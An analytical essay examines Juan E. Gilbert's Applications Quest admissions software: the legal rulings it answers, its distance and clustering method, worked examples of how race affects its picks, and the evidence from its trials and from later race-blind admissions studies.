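# Juan E. Gilbert's Argument That Software Can Diversify Admissions Without Racial Preference

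## The court rulings and the argument Gilbert built on them

Juan E. Gilbert is a computer scientist at the University of Florida, where he directs the Computing for Social Good Lab and formerly chaired his department, according to the University of Florida's *Celebrated researcher Juan Gilbert awarded NAAI membership* (2026). In response to two Supreme Court rulings of June 2003, he wrote Applications Quest, a program that compares qualified applicants on many attributes at once and recommends a varied group. He has argued since then that a university can use it to admit a diverse class without favoring anyone because of race.

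### The law from 2003 to 2023

The dispute over race in admissions predates Gilbert's software. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), a divided Supreme Court barred racial quotas but let universities consider an applicant's race as one factor among many (Bomboy, 2023, *Supreme Court rules against universities in affirmative action decision*). The ruling left open how much race could count and in what way.

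In two University of Michigan cases decided on the same day in June 2003, the Supreme Court allowed admissions offices to consider race but not to reduce it to a formula. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* it struck down the undergraduate college's system, which automatically gave every applicant from an underrepresented minority 20 points, a fifth of the total that guaranteed admission. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* it upheld the law school's policy, which had readers consider each file as a whole and let them give race more weight for one applicant than for another. *Secret Admissions* (Harpalani, 2023) contrasts the undergraduate system's mechanical use of race with the law school's individual review.

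Michigan's voters went further in November 2006 by approving Proposal 2, a state constitutional amendment that forbids public universities to "discriminate against, or grant preferential treatment to" any person or group on the basis of race, sex, color, ethnicity or national origin. California's voters had adopted nearly the same wording ten years earlier.

*Fisher v. University of Texas* (2013) made it harder for universities in states without such a ban to consider race in admissions. A university had to satisfy a judge that it had "no workable race-neutral alternatives" for getting the diversity it wanted. If a "nonracial approach" would work nearly as well without undue cost, the university could not consider race. (Texas eventually won the case, by four votes to three, in 2016.) In *Schuette v. Coalition to Defend Affirmative Action* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld Proposal 2, ruling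 that a state's voters may forbid race-conscious admissions. It did not rule that such admissions were unlawful. On June 29, 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College*, the Court held the race-conscious admissions programs of Harvard and the University of North Carolina unconstitutional.

For most of that period, a public university's legal duties depended on its state. Public universities in Texas could give race some weight if they reviewed each applicant individually and could show that nothing else would work, while those in Michigan could give no racial preference after 2006. Gilbert tends to conflate these two sets of rules in his argument.

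### Gilbert's argument

In a 2014 interview, Vice's *Behind the Color-Blind Diversity Algorithm for College Admissions*, Gilbert recalled that both sides had claimed victory in June 2003, from which he concluded that neither had won. His own answer took shape over the following decade, in interviews and in papers with colleagues. It comes to this:

1. The law forbids giving an applicant an advantage because of race. It does not forbid considering race.
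2. Human readers cannot show that they have kept to that line. Individual review is expensive, and a second set of readers might well choose different people.
3. A program can compare applicants on every attribute in the same way, race included, and the university can prove from its workings that no attribute received special treatment.
4. So a university with more qualified applicants than places can admit a diverse class and defend its choices in court.

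Gilbert's argument depends on the difference between considering race and giving it preference. He told Vice that universities misread a ban on preference as a ban on any use of race because "no one knows how to consider it without giving it preference."

Gilbert's distinction between considering race and giving preference based on it fits the text of Proposal 2 fairly well, since the amendment prohibits preferential treatment and doesn't mention consideration. But the amendment also prohibits discrimination, and an opponent could reply that any use of race that changes who gets in discriminates against the applicants who lose their places. The distinction fits *Grutter* badly. The law school's readers could count race in an applicant's favor, which is a preference in the ordinary sense, and the Court allowed it because they weighed race person by person. In *Gratz*, the Court rejected the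 automatic award of points. Between 2003 and 2023, federal law therefore distinguished automatic from individual uses of race, while Gilbert distinguished preference from consideration. His rule is stricter than *Grutter* because it allows no preference, but looser because it allows a program to apply one comparison to every pair of files, which is a highly mechanical procedure even if nobody receives points. A court might have considered such a program closer to the one in *Gratz* than he assumed.

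Gilbert and Lewis do not mention that uncertainty in *An Investigation of Computational Holistic Evaluation of Admissions Applications* (2008). They assert that Applications Quest complies with every legal decision on affirmative action because it prefers no attribute. This is a legal conclusion from a computer scientist and an education scholar, and they cite no court that had examined the program.

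### Cost and reproducibility

Gilbert's earliest stated worry was the cost of reviewing applications individually. After *Gratz*, universities that had scored applications by points had to pay people to read them. Michigan spent roughly an extra $1.8 million on its new process and Ohio State an extra $250,000, according to The EDU Ledger's 2004 article *Programming for Diversity*. Most of that money went to hiring dozens of admissions counselors, yet both universities enrolled slightly lower shares of underrepresented minorities that fall. Gilbert feared that other institutions would decide individual review was "too hard" and give up on diversity because of the expense or the threat of a lawsuit.

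Some retreat from race-conscious programs followed, apparently driven more by fear of litigation than by cost. Gilbert and Lewis describe Northeastern University opening to white students a scholarship meant to raise Black enrollment, and a Nebraska bill to rename a $2.9 million minority scholarship program and remove references to Black and other minority students. They also cite an affirmative action opponent's estimate that over 100 colleges had voluntarily dropped racial restrictions from their programs.

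The Michigan figure makes the savings from Applications Quest look more certain than they are. Gilbert has explained that the program does not read essays and processes an application only after people have read it, so a university would still have to pay its readers. It might save on the later work of comparing thousands of rated files with one another, the stage at which he thinks human judgment fails.

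Gilbert and Lewis object to human judgment in admissions mainly because they think its results cannot be reproduced. Their example is the University of California at Los Angeles, which adopted whole-file review after sharp criticism of its falling minority enrollment. That enrollment then rose by 2.2%, but they object that nobody could repeat the result. They propose a test in which two teams of admissions officers, trained in the same review process, each fill 20 places from the same 200 academically qualified applications. If nothing guarantees that both teams will pick the same 20 people, they argue, the process is subjective, and no officer can prove that race did not determine a decision.

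This is a thought experiment, and they report no trial of it. The standard is also very high, because the two teams must agree on all 20 names. Teams drawing names from a hat would agree on two on average (20 × 20 ÷ 200), and trained readers would presumably land somewhere between 2 and 20. Two teams that shared 17 names would fail the test, but few people would call their process arbitrary.

The more serious difficulty is that the Court never asked for reproducibility. It struck down Michigan's point system, under which any two clerks with the same file would have reached the same total, and upheld the law school's review, which two teams might easily have carried out differently. If anything, the 2003 rulings favored the kind of judgment that Gilbert and Lewis call unscientific.

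Reproducibility does offer evidence, and there was demand for it. Bradford Wilson, then the executive director of the National Association of Scholars, a group opposed to race-conscious affirmative action, told The EDU Ledger that his side wanted to know "how much emphasis is being placed on race in admissions." A university that runs a fixed procedure can answer that question. Gilbert and Lewis overstate what the university would have to prove, since "beyond any reasonable doubt" is the standard for criminal trials and admissions challenges like these are civil suits. But *Fisher* did put the burden on the university, and a written procedure is easier to defend than the recollections of forty readers. It is also easier to attack, because a record that lists race among the inputs gives a plaintiff evidence that a reader's private judgment would not.

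Gilbert and Johnson (2013), in *A Study of Admissions Software for Achieving Diversity*, likewise present the program as a way to achieve "clear, equitable, and reproducible policies." The results are reproducible only if the attributes and essay scores stay the same. The university chooses the attributes and its readers score the essays, so two teams working separately could run the same software on the same 200 applicants and get different lists of 20.

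### The capacity problem

Gilbert attributes the continuing lawsuits to a shortage of places rather than to race, an explanation he has emphasized more over the years. A university with more qualified applicants than places must reject some of them, and some of those rejected will want to know why. Race, he told Vice, is "an easy target for blame." If universities could not consider race at all, he argues, rejected applicants would blame the advantages given to athletes or alumni's children. He added that if there were room for everyone who qualified, there would be no affirmative action to argue about.

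He repeated the point in May 2024, eleven months after the Harvard ruling, on the Association for Computing Machinery's podcast ACM ByteCast (2024). He said the Supreme Court had been "addressing the wrong problem." He argued that the justices had ruled in 2003 and again in 2023, yet the issue was still not going away, since people were "already talking about legacies." He illustrated the capacity problem with an employer who has two openings, time for five interviews and about fifty qualified applicants. The employer has to turn away about forty-five qualified people without an interview and can decide only which ones.

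This is persuasive as an account of motive. If racial preference decided two of the 20 places in the earlier example of 200 applicants, two of the 180 rejected applicants lost out because of it, and the other 178 were rejected for lack of room. All 180 can suspect that they are among the two, because a rejection letter does not tell them. Most of the resentment would be misplaced, much as Gilbert thinks.

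The scarcity of places explains why rejected applicants look for a cause, but it doesn't show that race played no part in a given rejection. At Harvard, the suspicion that race played a part had a basis in fact. Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism* describes a four-step process in which admissions officers considered race, along with numerous other factors, at every step. An applicant who sues to end a policy also doesn't have to show that she would otherwise have been admitted, because having to compete on unequal terms is a sufficient injury.

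Gilbert's prediction about legacies came true, but it supports his argument less than it seems to. People object to legacy admissions because some colleges do favor the children of alumni. Their objection to a real preference doesn't fit well with the idea that people disappointed by admissions decisions will blame whatever they can find. The continued litigation is also weak evidence, because opponents of racial preference objected on principle and would have done so even if Harvard had doubled its class.

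The program does not create any more places. With 200 applicants and 20 openings, it still turns away 180 people, and by Gilbert's own theory they will look for something to blame. The software is an obvious candidate. The university would have a better-documented reply to give them, which has some value but falls far short of solving the problem he says the Court missed.

### What "race-neutral" means here

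A race-neutral process does not take an applicant's race as an input, while a process without racial preference may do so as long as nobody gains an advantage from it. Gilbert claims only that his program gives no preference, but people who describe his work regularly call the program race-neutral.

The Vice headline uses the word "color-blind," but in the interview Gilbert says that the software "actually uses race, ethnicity, gender" and whatever else the university wants from its application form. The design he published in 2006 includes race as a nominal attribute, a category on which two applicants either match or do not. Gilbert and Lewis advise leaving race out when deciding who is qualified, then entering it into the program that chooses among the qualified applicants. A selection process is race-conscious if changing one applicant's race, and nothing else in the file, can change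 the recommendations. The 2006 design is race-conscious by this test.

The show notes for the 2024 ACM ByteCast episode *Juan Gilbert* describe Applications Quest as a technology that "removes the use of race, national origin, gender, etc." Gilbert does not say this in the transcript. He describes diversity across many attributes, "not just race, gender, etc.," which implies that race is still one of them. The writer of the notes may have misheard his remark that if you "take those things away" people will move on to the next thing, but he is talking there about what rejected applicants blame. The notes are poor evidence that he changed the design after the Harvard ruling.

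The distinction had legal consequences well before 2023. Gilbert said in 2014 that a university now had to show both that it had tried race-neutral alternatives and that it had given no preferential treatment, and that his software could do this. But with race among its inputs, Applications Quest was a race-conscious method rather than the "nonracial approach" the justices had in mind in *Fisher*, and it would have needed the same justification as other race-conscious methods. If race had been left out, the software would have counted as a race-neutral alternative, and if it had then worked about as well, the university would have lost its legal ground for considering race.

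During argument in a 2006 case about school integration, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg said she found it hard to see how one could have "a racial objective but a nonracial means to get there." Gilbert and Lewis quote her remark as a summary of the whole debate. They give up on nonracial means and propose using race but treating it like everything else on the application form.

Gilbert leaves the choice of attributes to the admissions office, so a university could still run the program race-neutrally by not entering race. The class would then vary on the attributes the office did enter, such as family income or home region. Its racial diversity would depend on how closely those attributes tracked race among that year's applicants.

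### Gilbert on admissions since the Harvard ruling

Gilbert has said little publicly on the subject since June 2023. After the podcast, he gave a talk called "The Power of AI in Admissions" at a biomedical training conference in Dallas on October 8, 2024. It is the last talk on admissions listed in his *Research Statement*, whose record runs to March 31, 2026; the later titles are mostly about voting and technology for the social good. In April 2026 he discussed biased algorithms with a student newspaper, The Alligator, and remarked that definitions of fairness are in the "eye of the beholder" (*For some UF researchers, the race to build AI is outpacing efforts*, 2026). The article does not mention the admissions rulings. He appears to have made no public statement in 2025 or 2026 about race in admissions or what the Harvard decision means for his program.

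His vocabulary may have shifted. A talk he gave in January 2021 had "Increasing Diversity in College Admissions" in its title, and the 2024 title omits "diversity". The Computing for Social Good Lab's *Innovations*, an undated page on his site, presents Applications Quest as help for officials who have more qualified applicants than slots and does not mention race. He was already making the capacity argument in 2014, however, and a few titles are weak evidence of a retreat under legal pressure. They also do not show whether he would now tell a university to leave race out.

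## How Applications Quest compares and selects applicants

Applications Quest measures how much each pair of qualified applicants differs, groups similar applicants into clusters, and recommends the most unusual members of each cluster. The 2006 design is simple enough to work through by hand for a small pool.

### Measuring the difference between two applicants

Admissions staff first screen out applicants who fall short of the minimum requirements, choose which attributes to enter, and rate essays and personal statements from 1 to 10. The program then rescales grades, test scores and essay ratings to run from 0 to 1. For nominal attributes such as race, gender and major, it records 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch.

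For two applicants i and j, the difference is

d(i, j) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + the number of nominal attributes on which i and j differ

where the sum runs over the rescaled numbers and ratings. Mathematicians call this the squared Euclidean distance. It is the straight-line distance between two points, extended to as many dimensions as there are attributes, without the final square root. Gilbert omits the root to save a step of computation.

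For nominal attributes, the formula records only whether two applicants differ, not by how much. Gilbert asked Vice's interviewer to consider the difference between a physics major and an economics major, or between an African American and a Hispanic applicant. The formula gives 1 in both cases, and it would also give 1 for a physics major and a dance major. Two applicants who tick the same box count as identical on that attribute, however different their lives have been. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *A goal of diversity, without litigation* (2008), Lisa Zhu, who chaired the United Minorities Council at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly objected that the program dealt with diversity only "on a macro level."

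Gilbert reports differences on a scale from 0% for identical applications to 100% for completely opposite ones. He does not explain how he converts d to this scale, but dividing d by the number of attributes would work, since each attribute adds at most 1. The Difference Index of a group is the average difference across all its pairs.

The program stores the difference for every pair of applicants in a table. A pool of n applicants has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 applicants produce 499,500. Gilbert's case for using a computer is strongest here, because no admissions office could make that many comparisons by hand.

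### Forming clusters and choosing from them

Staff next tell the program how many clusters to form and how many applicants to recommend from each. It can form the clusters in two ways:

- **Divisive.** The program takes the two most different applicants in the pool as the centers of two clusters and places everyone else with the center they resemble more. It then splits the largest cluster in the same way and continues until it has the number that staff requested.
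- **Agglomerative.** Each applicant starts alone. The program repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters, judging similarity by the average difference between their members, until it reaches the requested number.

The two methods can produce different clusters from the same pool.

Gilbert originally left the choice within each cluster to admissions officers. Mason (2004), in *Computer program tackles diversity in college admissions*, reported that they could pick at random or by criteria such as community service. By 2006 the program made its own recommendations, selecting the most different applications in each cluster to raise the Difference Index. Gilbert and Lewis describe the selected applicant as the cluster's "most holistically novel" member. These descriptions are somewhat ambiguous, because the applicant who differs most from the rest of a cluster is not always the one who adds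 most to the variety of the final group.

Gilbert's published example is a pool of 754 graduate applicants in 75 clusters. With two picks from each cluster, the program recommends up to 150 people, about a fifth of the pool. The Difference Index was 49.90% for the whole pool and 52.96% for the recommended applicants. A random draw of 150 would on average have the same index as the pool, so the program's selection scored about three percentage points higher than a random one would on average. The example shows that the program can raise its own measure somewhat, but not how much of the gain came from race, citizenship, grades or other attributes.

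### How equal treatment favors rare applicants

Gilbert and Lewis claim that the program prefers no attribute. This is correct in the sense that each attribute can add at most 1 to the difference between two people, but in practice the attributes have very unequal effects. The following calculations are illustrative and do not come from Gilbert's work.

If two applicants' rescaled GPAs differ by 0.3, their grades add 0.3² = 0.09 to the difference between them. Being of different races adds 1, about eleven times as much. Their GPAs would have to be at opposite ends of the scale to add as much.

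The imbalance could be even larger, depending on how the program rescales grades, which Gilbert does not specify. If a university requires a 3.0 and the program divides each GPA by 4, every applicant falls between 0.75 and 1. The largest possible gap in grades then adds 0.0625, a sixteenth of what a racial mismatch adds. Rescaling grades so that the lowest in the pool becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 would avoid this.

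Gower distance, a standard measure for data that mix numbers and categories, has the same problem. *Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables* (2019) warns that it tends to give categories much more weight than continuous numbers. Gower distance does not square the gaps, so a GPA gap of 0.3 would count as 0.3, and a category mismatch would weigh only about three times as much. Gilbert's formula has a stronger form of this tendency because it squares fractions, which makes them smaller.

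The effect on individuals depends on who else applied. In a pool of 90 applicants from group A and 10 from group B, an A applicant differs in race from 10 of the other 99 people, so race adds an average of 0.10 to that applicant's difference from the others. A B applicant differs in race from 90 of the other 99, so race adds an average of 0.91. The program applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule favors applicants who differ from those around them, so it tends to help members of group B.

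It would help members of group A just as much if they were the ten. In a large pool, a nominal attribute adds roughly 1 minus the share of applicants who have the same value, whatever that value is. Gilbert and Lewis describe a summer research program with 127 qualified applicants, of whom 85% were African or African American and 6.3% were white. In that pool, race would have added about 0.94 on average for a white applicant and 0.15 for a Black applicant.

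Other attributes work the same way. In the pool of 754, 257 applicants came from India and 201 from the United States. Citizenship adds an average of 0.66 for the Indian applicants, 0.73 for the Americans, and 1 for anyone who is the only applicant from a country. An attribute that splits the pool evenly, such as gender in a pool that is half women, adds the same amount for everyone and so gives nobody an advantage. Race affects the program's selections to the extent that the pool is racially lopsided, and many universities want the software because their pools are racially lopsided.

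Choosing a fixed number from each cluster can have a similar effect. One cluster in Gilbert's example had 18 members, so picking two gave each member a one-in-nine chance on average. Picking two from a cluster of four would give each member a one-in-two chance. People with unusual combinations of attributes tend to end up in smaller clusters than people with common ones.

Racial mismatches can push members of group B into clusters of their own, where race no longer distinguishes them from one another. Suppose the program divides the pool of 100 into ten clusters and picks one person from each. If the ten B applicants fill two of the clusters, two of them get in, a rate of 20%, against about 9% for the A applicants. If they fill only one cluster, both groups get in at 10%, so belonging to the smaller group helps on average but not always.

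Different weights could reduce the imbalance between race and grades. *Benchmarking distance-based partitioning methods for mixed-type data* (2022) cites Hennig and Liao's argument that a proper measure should control how much each variable counts, especially the nominal ones. *Clustering of Big Data with Mixed Features* (2020) proposes weights that make categories comparable with numbers. One option is to make every attribute contribute the same amount on average across all pairs. In the pool of 100, if rescaled GPAs had a standard deviation of 0.2, this would mean multiplying the GPA term by about 2.3. A racial mismatch would then count about five times as much as a GPA gap of 0.3, instead of eleven times. But race would still add nine times as much for a B applicant as for an A applicant, because reweighting an attribute does not change which applicants are rare.

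"Equal treatment" could therefore mean giving all attributes the same maximum influence or the same average influence. Gilbert chose the first, which is easier to explain, but this is still a choice about how much race should count.

### Changing or deleting an applicant's race

Six applicants are enough to show that race can change whom Applications Quest recommends. All six meet the minimum requirements, and the university has two places.

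| Applicant | GPA (rescaled) | Major | Home | Race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | Engineering | In state | A |
| Q | 0.6 | Engineering | In state | A |
| R | 0.5 | Engineering | In state | B |
| S | 0.2 | History | Out of state | A |
| T | 0.6 | History | Out of state | A |
| U | 0.7 | History | Out of state | A |

The most different pair is R and S. They differ in major, home and race, which adds 3, and their GPAs add 0.09, for a total of 3.09. With R and S as centers, the divisive method puts the three engineers in one cluster and the three historians in the other. The program then recommends from each cluster the person with the largest average difference from the other two. Among the historians that is S. The figures for the engineers depend on how race enters the calculation:

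| Engineer | R belongs to group B | R belongs to group A | Race column deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Q | 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| R | **1.085** | 0.085 | 0.085 |

With the original data, the program recommends R and S. If only R's race changes, from B to A, the clusters stay the same but the program recommends P and S. Choosing the most different pair with one member from each cluster gives the same results in both cases. Because R loses the place to P solely because of race, the method is race-conscious, which becomes a legal problem after 2023.

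Deleting the race column also gives the place to P, but deletion doesn't always hurt the minority applicant. If the university replaced race with a column for first-generation students, and R were the only such student, every difference between applicants would be the same as with race included, and R would get the place.

R's place depends on other applicants' race as well. If Q also belonged to group B, P would be the only engineer from group A, with an average difference of 1.125 compared with 0.585 for R. The program would then recommend P, even though nothing in R's application had changed.

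Applications Quest recommends S in every version, even though S has by far the lowest GPA of the six. The formula squares the gap between two grades, so it treats a low grade as just as unusual as a high one. Only the initial screening protects academic standards. *Computing diversity in undergraduate admissions decisions*, a separate evaluation of Gilbert's method, found that it "did not select well based on merit," although Gilbert's own trials suggest the opposite.

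### Gilbert's defense

Gilbert would deny that R received a racial preference. The program assigns no score to A or B, and it would have treated a lone A among B applicants the same way. An unusual home state or major can decide who gets a place, just as race did here. Gilbert told The Daily Pennsylvanian that race is "just one criteria" and that a university can prove it is not the deciding factor. He was describing the formula, in which race is one term among many.

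The example also exaggerates the influence of race because it uses only four attributes. Race can account for a quarter of the maximum difference between two people when there are four attributes, but only a twentieth when there are twenty. With twenty, many applicants would also be unusual in some other way. Gilbert's defense is strongest for a university that enters a long list of attributes, most of them distributed as unevenly among applicants as race is.

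Yet a small influence can decide a close case, and selective admissions consists largely of close cases. Gilbert's claim that race is not *the* deciding factor is reasonable for the program as a whole but false for R and P. In 2004 he told Mason that Michigan could have shown the woman who sued it her cluster on the screen and explained why others in it got in ahead of her. If P asked for that explanation, an honest officer would have to say that R's race made R differ more from the other engineers.

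Gilbert also defends the program on the grounds that it only recommends applicants. In the 2006 design, staff review the recommendations and decide whom to admit. They may also choose other people from the clusters, so an officer could compare P and R and prefer P. This answers the worry that a machine decides people's futures, but it weakens his argument about reproducibility. When staff depart from the recommendations, the final class depends more on the kind of judgment the software was supposed to replace.

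### The choices left to staff

Staff choose the settings for each run, and each choice can change who gets in.

The most important choice is which attributes to compare. Gilbert told Vice that an office can include legacy or first-generation status if it has the information. Staff also decide how to divide the categories. If a form has one box for "Hispanic", a Cuban American and a Mexican American count as a match, while separate boxes add 1 to the difference between them. If race and ethnicity occupy separate columns, a single difference in background may count twice.

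Staff can also change the weights. The version Mason described weighted all attributes equally by default but let users raise any weight, which Mason noted left room for abuse. Gilbert advised against using the feature: "If you didn't want it considered, you wouldn't put it on your application." This is a weak reason for equal weights, because applicants answer the questions the university asks and may not think all of them equally important.

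How the program handles blank answers could also matter. In the example with 754 applicants, the average GPA appears as about 1.08, which is too high for a figure rescaled to between 0 and 1 and implausibly low for a four-point scale. Many foreign applicants may have had no four-point GPA, and the program may have read the blanks as zeros. If so, an American with a 3.5 and an Indian with a blank would differ by 0.77 on grades in addition to 1 on citizenship, and GPA would partly be a second measure of nationality.

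The Difference Index also depends on which attributes are compared. Gilbert and Lewis report an index of 57.0% for one year's applicants to the summer research program and 29.1% for the next year's, and they attribute the drop to a change in the attributes on the application. In the pool of six, deleting the race column raises the index from 41.0% to 43.6%, although the applicants are the same. A university can therefore use the index to compare two groups chosen from one pool under one set of attributes, but not to show that this year's class is more diverse than last year's if the form has changed.

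The EDU Ledger's *Getting to Know Dr. Juan A. Gilbert*, a 2006 profile, adds that officers who have seen the clusters can "adjust the variables and regroup the students." An office might do this for an innocent reason, such as finding errors in a column, but it could also keep regrouping until it liked the racial makeup of the result. Ten optional attributes allow 1,024 possible lists to enter, and the office could also vary the number of clusters or the clustering method. Each run would be reproducible and would apply one rule to every applicant, but the office would exercise its preference by choosing which run to keep.

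A university could guard against this by fixing the settings before it sees any applications and keeping a record of every run, but Gilbert's published design does not require either step.

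## What the trials show about diversity and academic level

Gilbert and his colleagues report that Applications Quest recommends more varied groups than committees choose, at the same academic level and in much less time. They measure variety by the Difference Index, and the program picks people to raise that index, so a higher index shows that the program works as designed. It is poor evidence about racial diversity, and in one trial a higher index may well have come with fewer Black students.

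### A summer program for minority students

Gilbert and Lewis report two years of real selections for a summer research program in science and engineering at a university in the Southeast. The program had served minority students since the late 1990s and took 50 a year. After legal challenges to similar programs, its organizers opened it to applicants of every race and used Gilbert's software to choose among those who qualified.

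In the first year, 127 applicants qualified. They needed a GPA of at least 3.0 and averaged 3.43. About 108 were African or African American, eight were white and four were Latino, and 103 of the 127 were women. The software compared them on race, gender, grades, current institution, major, first-generation status and other attributes. The Difference Index was 57.0% for the whole pool and 62.3% for the 50 applicants the software recommended.

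White applications rose sharply the next year, and the qualified pool grew by 38.6% to 176 (Gilbert and Lewis incorrectly give 35.6%). The index was 29.1% for the pool and 39.23% for the 50 recommended, a gain of 10.13 points, not the 10.17 they give. The gain nearly doubled, but the software did not necessarily do better, because the application form had changed and it could be more selective with 176 people competing for 50 places.

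In the first year's pool, more racial variety meant fewer Black students. If, hypothetically, the software had recommended all 19 applicants who were not Black and 31 who were, the Black share would have fallen from 85% to 62%. The share of pairs who differed in race would have risen from 27% to 58%, counting the seven applicants outside the three named groups as one group. Gilbert and Lewis tabulate the race, gender and grades of the students recommended, but their discussion relies on the index and does not address whether the Black share rose or fell. This is a large omission because the program exists to serve minority students.

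Gilbert and Lewis also do not report whom the organizers would have chosen themselves, so the software's choices cannot be compared with human judgment. They do not follow the students afterward, although these students actually attended and the organizers could have tracked them.

### Comparisons with committees

Gilbert and Johnson compared Applications Quest's recommendations with an admissions committee's choices at a research university in the South, which they call "Experiment University". They gave the software the committee's own requirements. The group it recommended was more holistically diverse than the committee's and had the same level of academic achievement.

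Gilbert told Vice in 2014 that he had "over 30 cases" in which a university gave him the previous year's applications and he compared the people its committee had admitted with those the software would have picked. He said the software's group was always more diverse and always matched the committee's academically, and that the software took a fraction of the time. He did not name the universities or give figures.

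The software's groups had the higher index in all thirty comparisons, but the comparisons favored the software because it was designed to select for a high index. The committees had made their choices for their own reasons before anyone calculated one. Another win for the software would therefore add almost no evidence. It would be more informative to compare the two groups on something neither was chosen to maximize, such as the number of high schools they came from, or to report the racial makeup of each group separately.

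The academic result is more interesting because the formula does not reward high grades. Gilbert takes it as proof that universities need not sacrifice quality for diversity. But everyone in the pool has already met the academic requirements, and a group chosen without regard to grades will usually have about the same average as the pool. If qualified applicants' GPAs average 3.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15, a random draw of 150 applicants will nearly always average between 3.67 and 3.73. The software could have matched the committee because the committee was also choosing on other grounds by that stage. *Computing diversity in undergraduate admissions decisions*, a separate evaluation, reached a less favorable conclusion about merit, so the claim of equal quality is also in dispute.

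Retrospective trials cannot show how applicants whom the software recommended but the committee rejected would have done, because they never enrolled. The trials also don't show who would have accepted an offer, and a diverse list of recommendations can lead to a much less diverse class. In Texas, students in the top tenth of their high school class were guaranteed admission to the state's two flagship universities, but only 29% of the Black students in that group enrolled at one of them, compared with 48% of the white students. These figures come from a 2015 study by Sandra Black, Kalena Cortes and Jane Arnold Lincove, summarized in The Journalist's Resource's *Building student diversity without affirmative action in college admissions* (2023).

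In the latest documented trial, the University of Florida's admissions office piloted the software for reviewing scholarship applications. Gilbert, Roth and colleagues (2018), in *Applications Quest*, a conference session in New Orleans, again reported that the software made diverse recommendations that matched the academic level of a multi-person committee's selections, in a fraction of the time. Florida had already ended race-based affirmative action at its public universities, so whether race was among the inputs matters a good deal, but the session description does not include this information.

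Gilbert took part in all of these trials. Inventors usually test their own inventions first, but fifteen years of favorable results would be more convincing if independent researchers had produced some of them. No trial appears to have followed students after admission.

### Who has used the program

Gilbert wrote the software at Auburn University. In 2004 Auburn was negotiating a license with Education Systems, Inc., a California maker of enrollment software, and hoped to have the product on the market for the fall 2005 admissions season, according to The EDU Ledger. Two years later Auburn and Gilbert were offering it for free, and half a dozen universities were "quietly testing" it, according to The EDU Ledger's profile of him.

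In 2008 Auburn became the first university to announce that it would use the program, starting with the undergraduate class of 2013. Gilbert told The Daily Pennsylvanian that more than half a dozen others had used it, but that a confidentiality agreement kept him from naming them. The University of Pennsylvania was not interested. Its interim dean of admissions, Eric Kaplan, doubted that software could make the "very fine distinctions" needed to choose among extraordinary applicants.

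Vice reported in 2014 that Clemson and Auburn were using the program in admissions, and Florida later piloted it. Gilbert has worked at all three of these universities, the only publicly named users. There is little sign of demand from elsewhere, though an inventor would naturally start at his own university. The unnamed users might show wider demand if they could be identified.

It is unclear whether any university uses Applications Quest now, since there seems to be no public sign of its use after the 2018 pilot. Auburn University's *We Attract the Best and the Brightest*, a recent page for applicants, describes an admissions committee that evaluates multiple factors and treats high school performance as the main predictor of success. A university could run such a process with or without the software.

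### What happens when a college removes race

Other researchers have studied selection without race in more detail than Gilbert has, though not with his program. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), in *Ending Affirmative Action Harms Diversity Without Improving Academic Merit*, examined software for choosing which applications a college reads first. Their data covered 59,833 applications from four years at a highly selective, engineering-focused university. They trained a model on three years of the university's decisions, used it to rank the 15,540 applicants of 2022–23 by their predicted chance of admission, and looked at the top fifth.

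Underrepresented minorities (Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants) made up 53% of that top group when race was among the inputs and 20% when it was not. Without race, the average test score rose from the 97.0th to the 97.8th percentile, a difference of roughly ten points on the SAT. When the researchers also removed sex, family income, citizenship, parents' education and other things an applicant cannot control, the minority share fell to 15%.

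The model was trained on the decisions of an admissions office that considered race, so removing race largely undid a preference it had learned. Applications Quest favors applicants who are rare in the current pool, regardless of past decisions, and underrepresented minorities were only 16% of this pool. Removing race would probably reduce their share of its recommendations too, but this study doesn't show by how much. The gap between 20% and 15% offers a hint, since background attributes other than race preserved some racial diversity, but far less than the 33 points lost when race was removed.

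Lee and colleagues also retrained their model 1,000 times on different random samples of the same past applications. Only 9% of applicants landed in the top fifth almost every time, and for 31% the outcome depended on which sample was used. When the model excluded race, those figures were 5% and 42%. This bears on Gilbert's case for reproducibility because each model would rank the same applicants identically if run again, yet for many people the result was close to luck. Applications Quest has no training data, but the settings that staff choose could make its results arbitrary in the same way.

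Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria (2025), in *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit*, studied the whole range of American colleges. They used self-reported records from more than 500,000 people who applied between 2012 and 2020 to estimate how much colleges weighed grades, test scores and race, then simulated admissions with every applicant treated as white. At the 34 most selective colleges, which enroll about 3% of students, the African American share of those admitted fell by 38%, the Hispanic share fell by 27%, and average SAT scores rose by about ten points. Little changed at the less selective colleges that enroll over three-quarters of students.

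Colleges with room for most of their qualified applicants gave race little or no weight, which partly supports Gilbert's idea that the dispute comes from a shortage of places. It also means software like his could matter at only a small fraction of colleges, though these are the ones people sue over admissions.

Sirolly and colleagues acknowledge limits to their estimates. Applicants chose whether to report their results, and successful ones seem to have reported more often. The most selective colleges admitted 22.8% of applicants in these data, compared with 12.8% in federal figures. The estimated effect of race also includes the effects of anything correlated with race but missing from the data, such as family income, which a college may still consider. Finally, the simulation assumes that colleges change nothing else, so it leaves out any replacement for racial preference, including Gilbert's.

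### Enrollment where racial preference has ended

Michigan has had since 2006 to look for alternatives to racial preferences under Proposal 2, the kind of law that Gilbert's argument fits best. The University of Michigan's underrepresented minority enrollment reached 13.5% in 2021, slightly above its level in the year before Proposal 2. The Journalist's Resource attributes the recovery to an influx of Hispanic students; Black and Native American enrollment did not recover. The university's lawyers, who had reason to stress the difficulty because they were supporting affirmative action, told the Supreme Court in 2022 that the effort had taken "over 15 years and counting" and vast resources. But the number of Hispanic students in American public schools nearly doubled between 2000 and 2022, so some of the recovery would probably have happened without that effort.

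The Michigan figures also show how a single total can hide a drop in one group, since minority enrollment as a whole recovered while Black enrollment did not. The Difference Index could hide such a change even more easily because it combines many more things than race.

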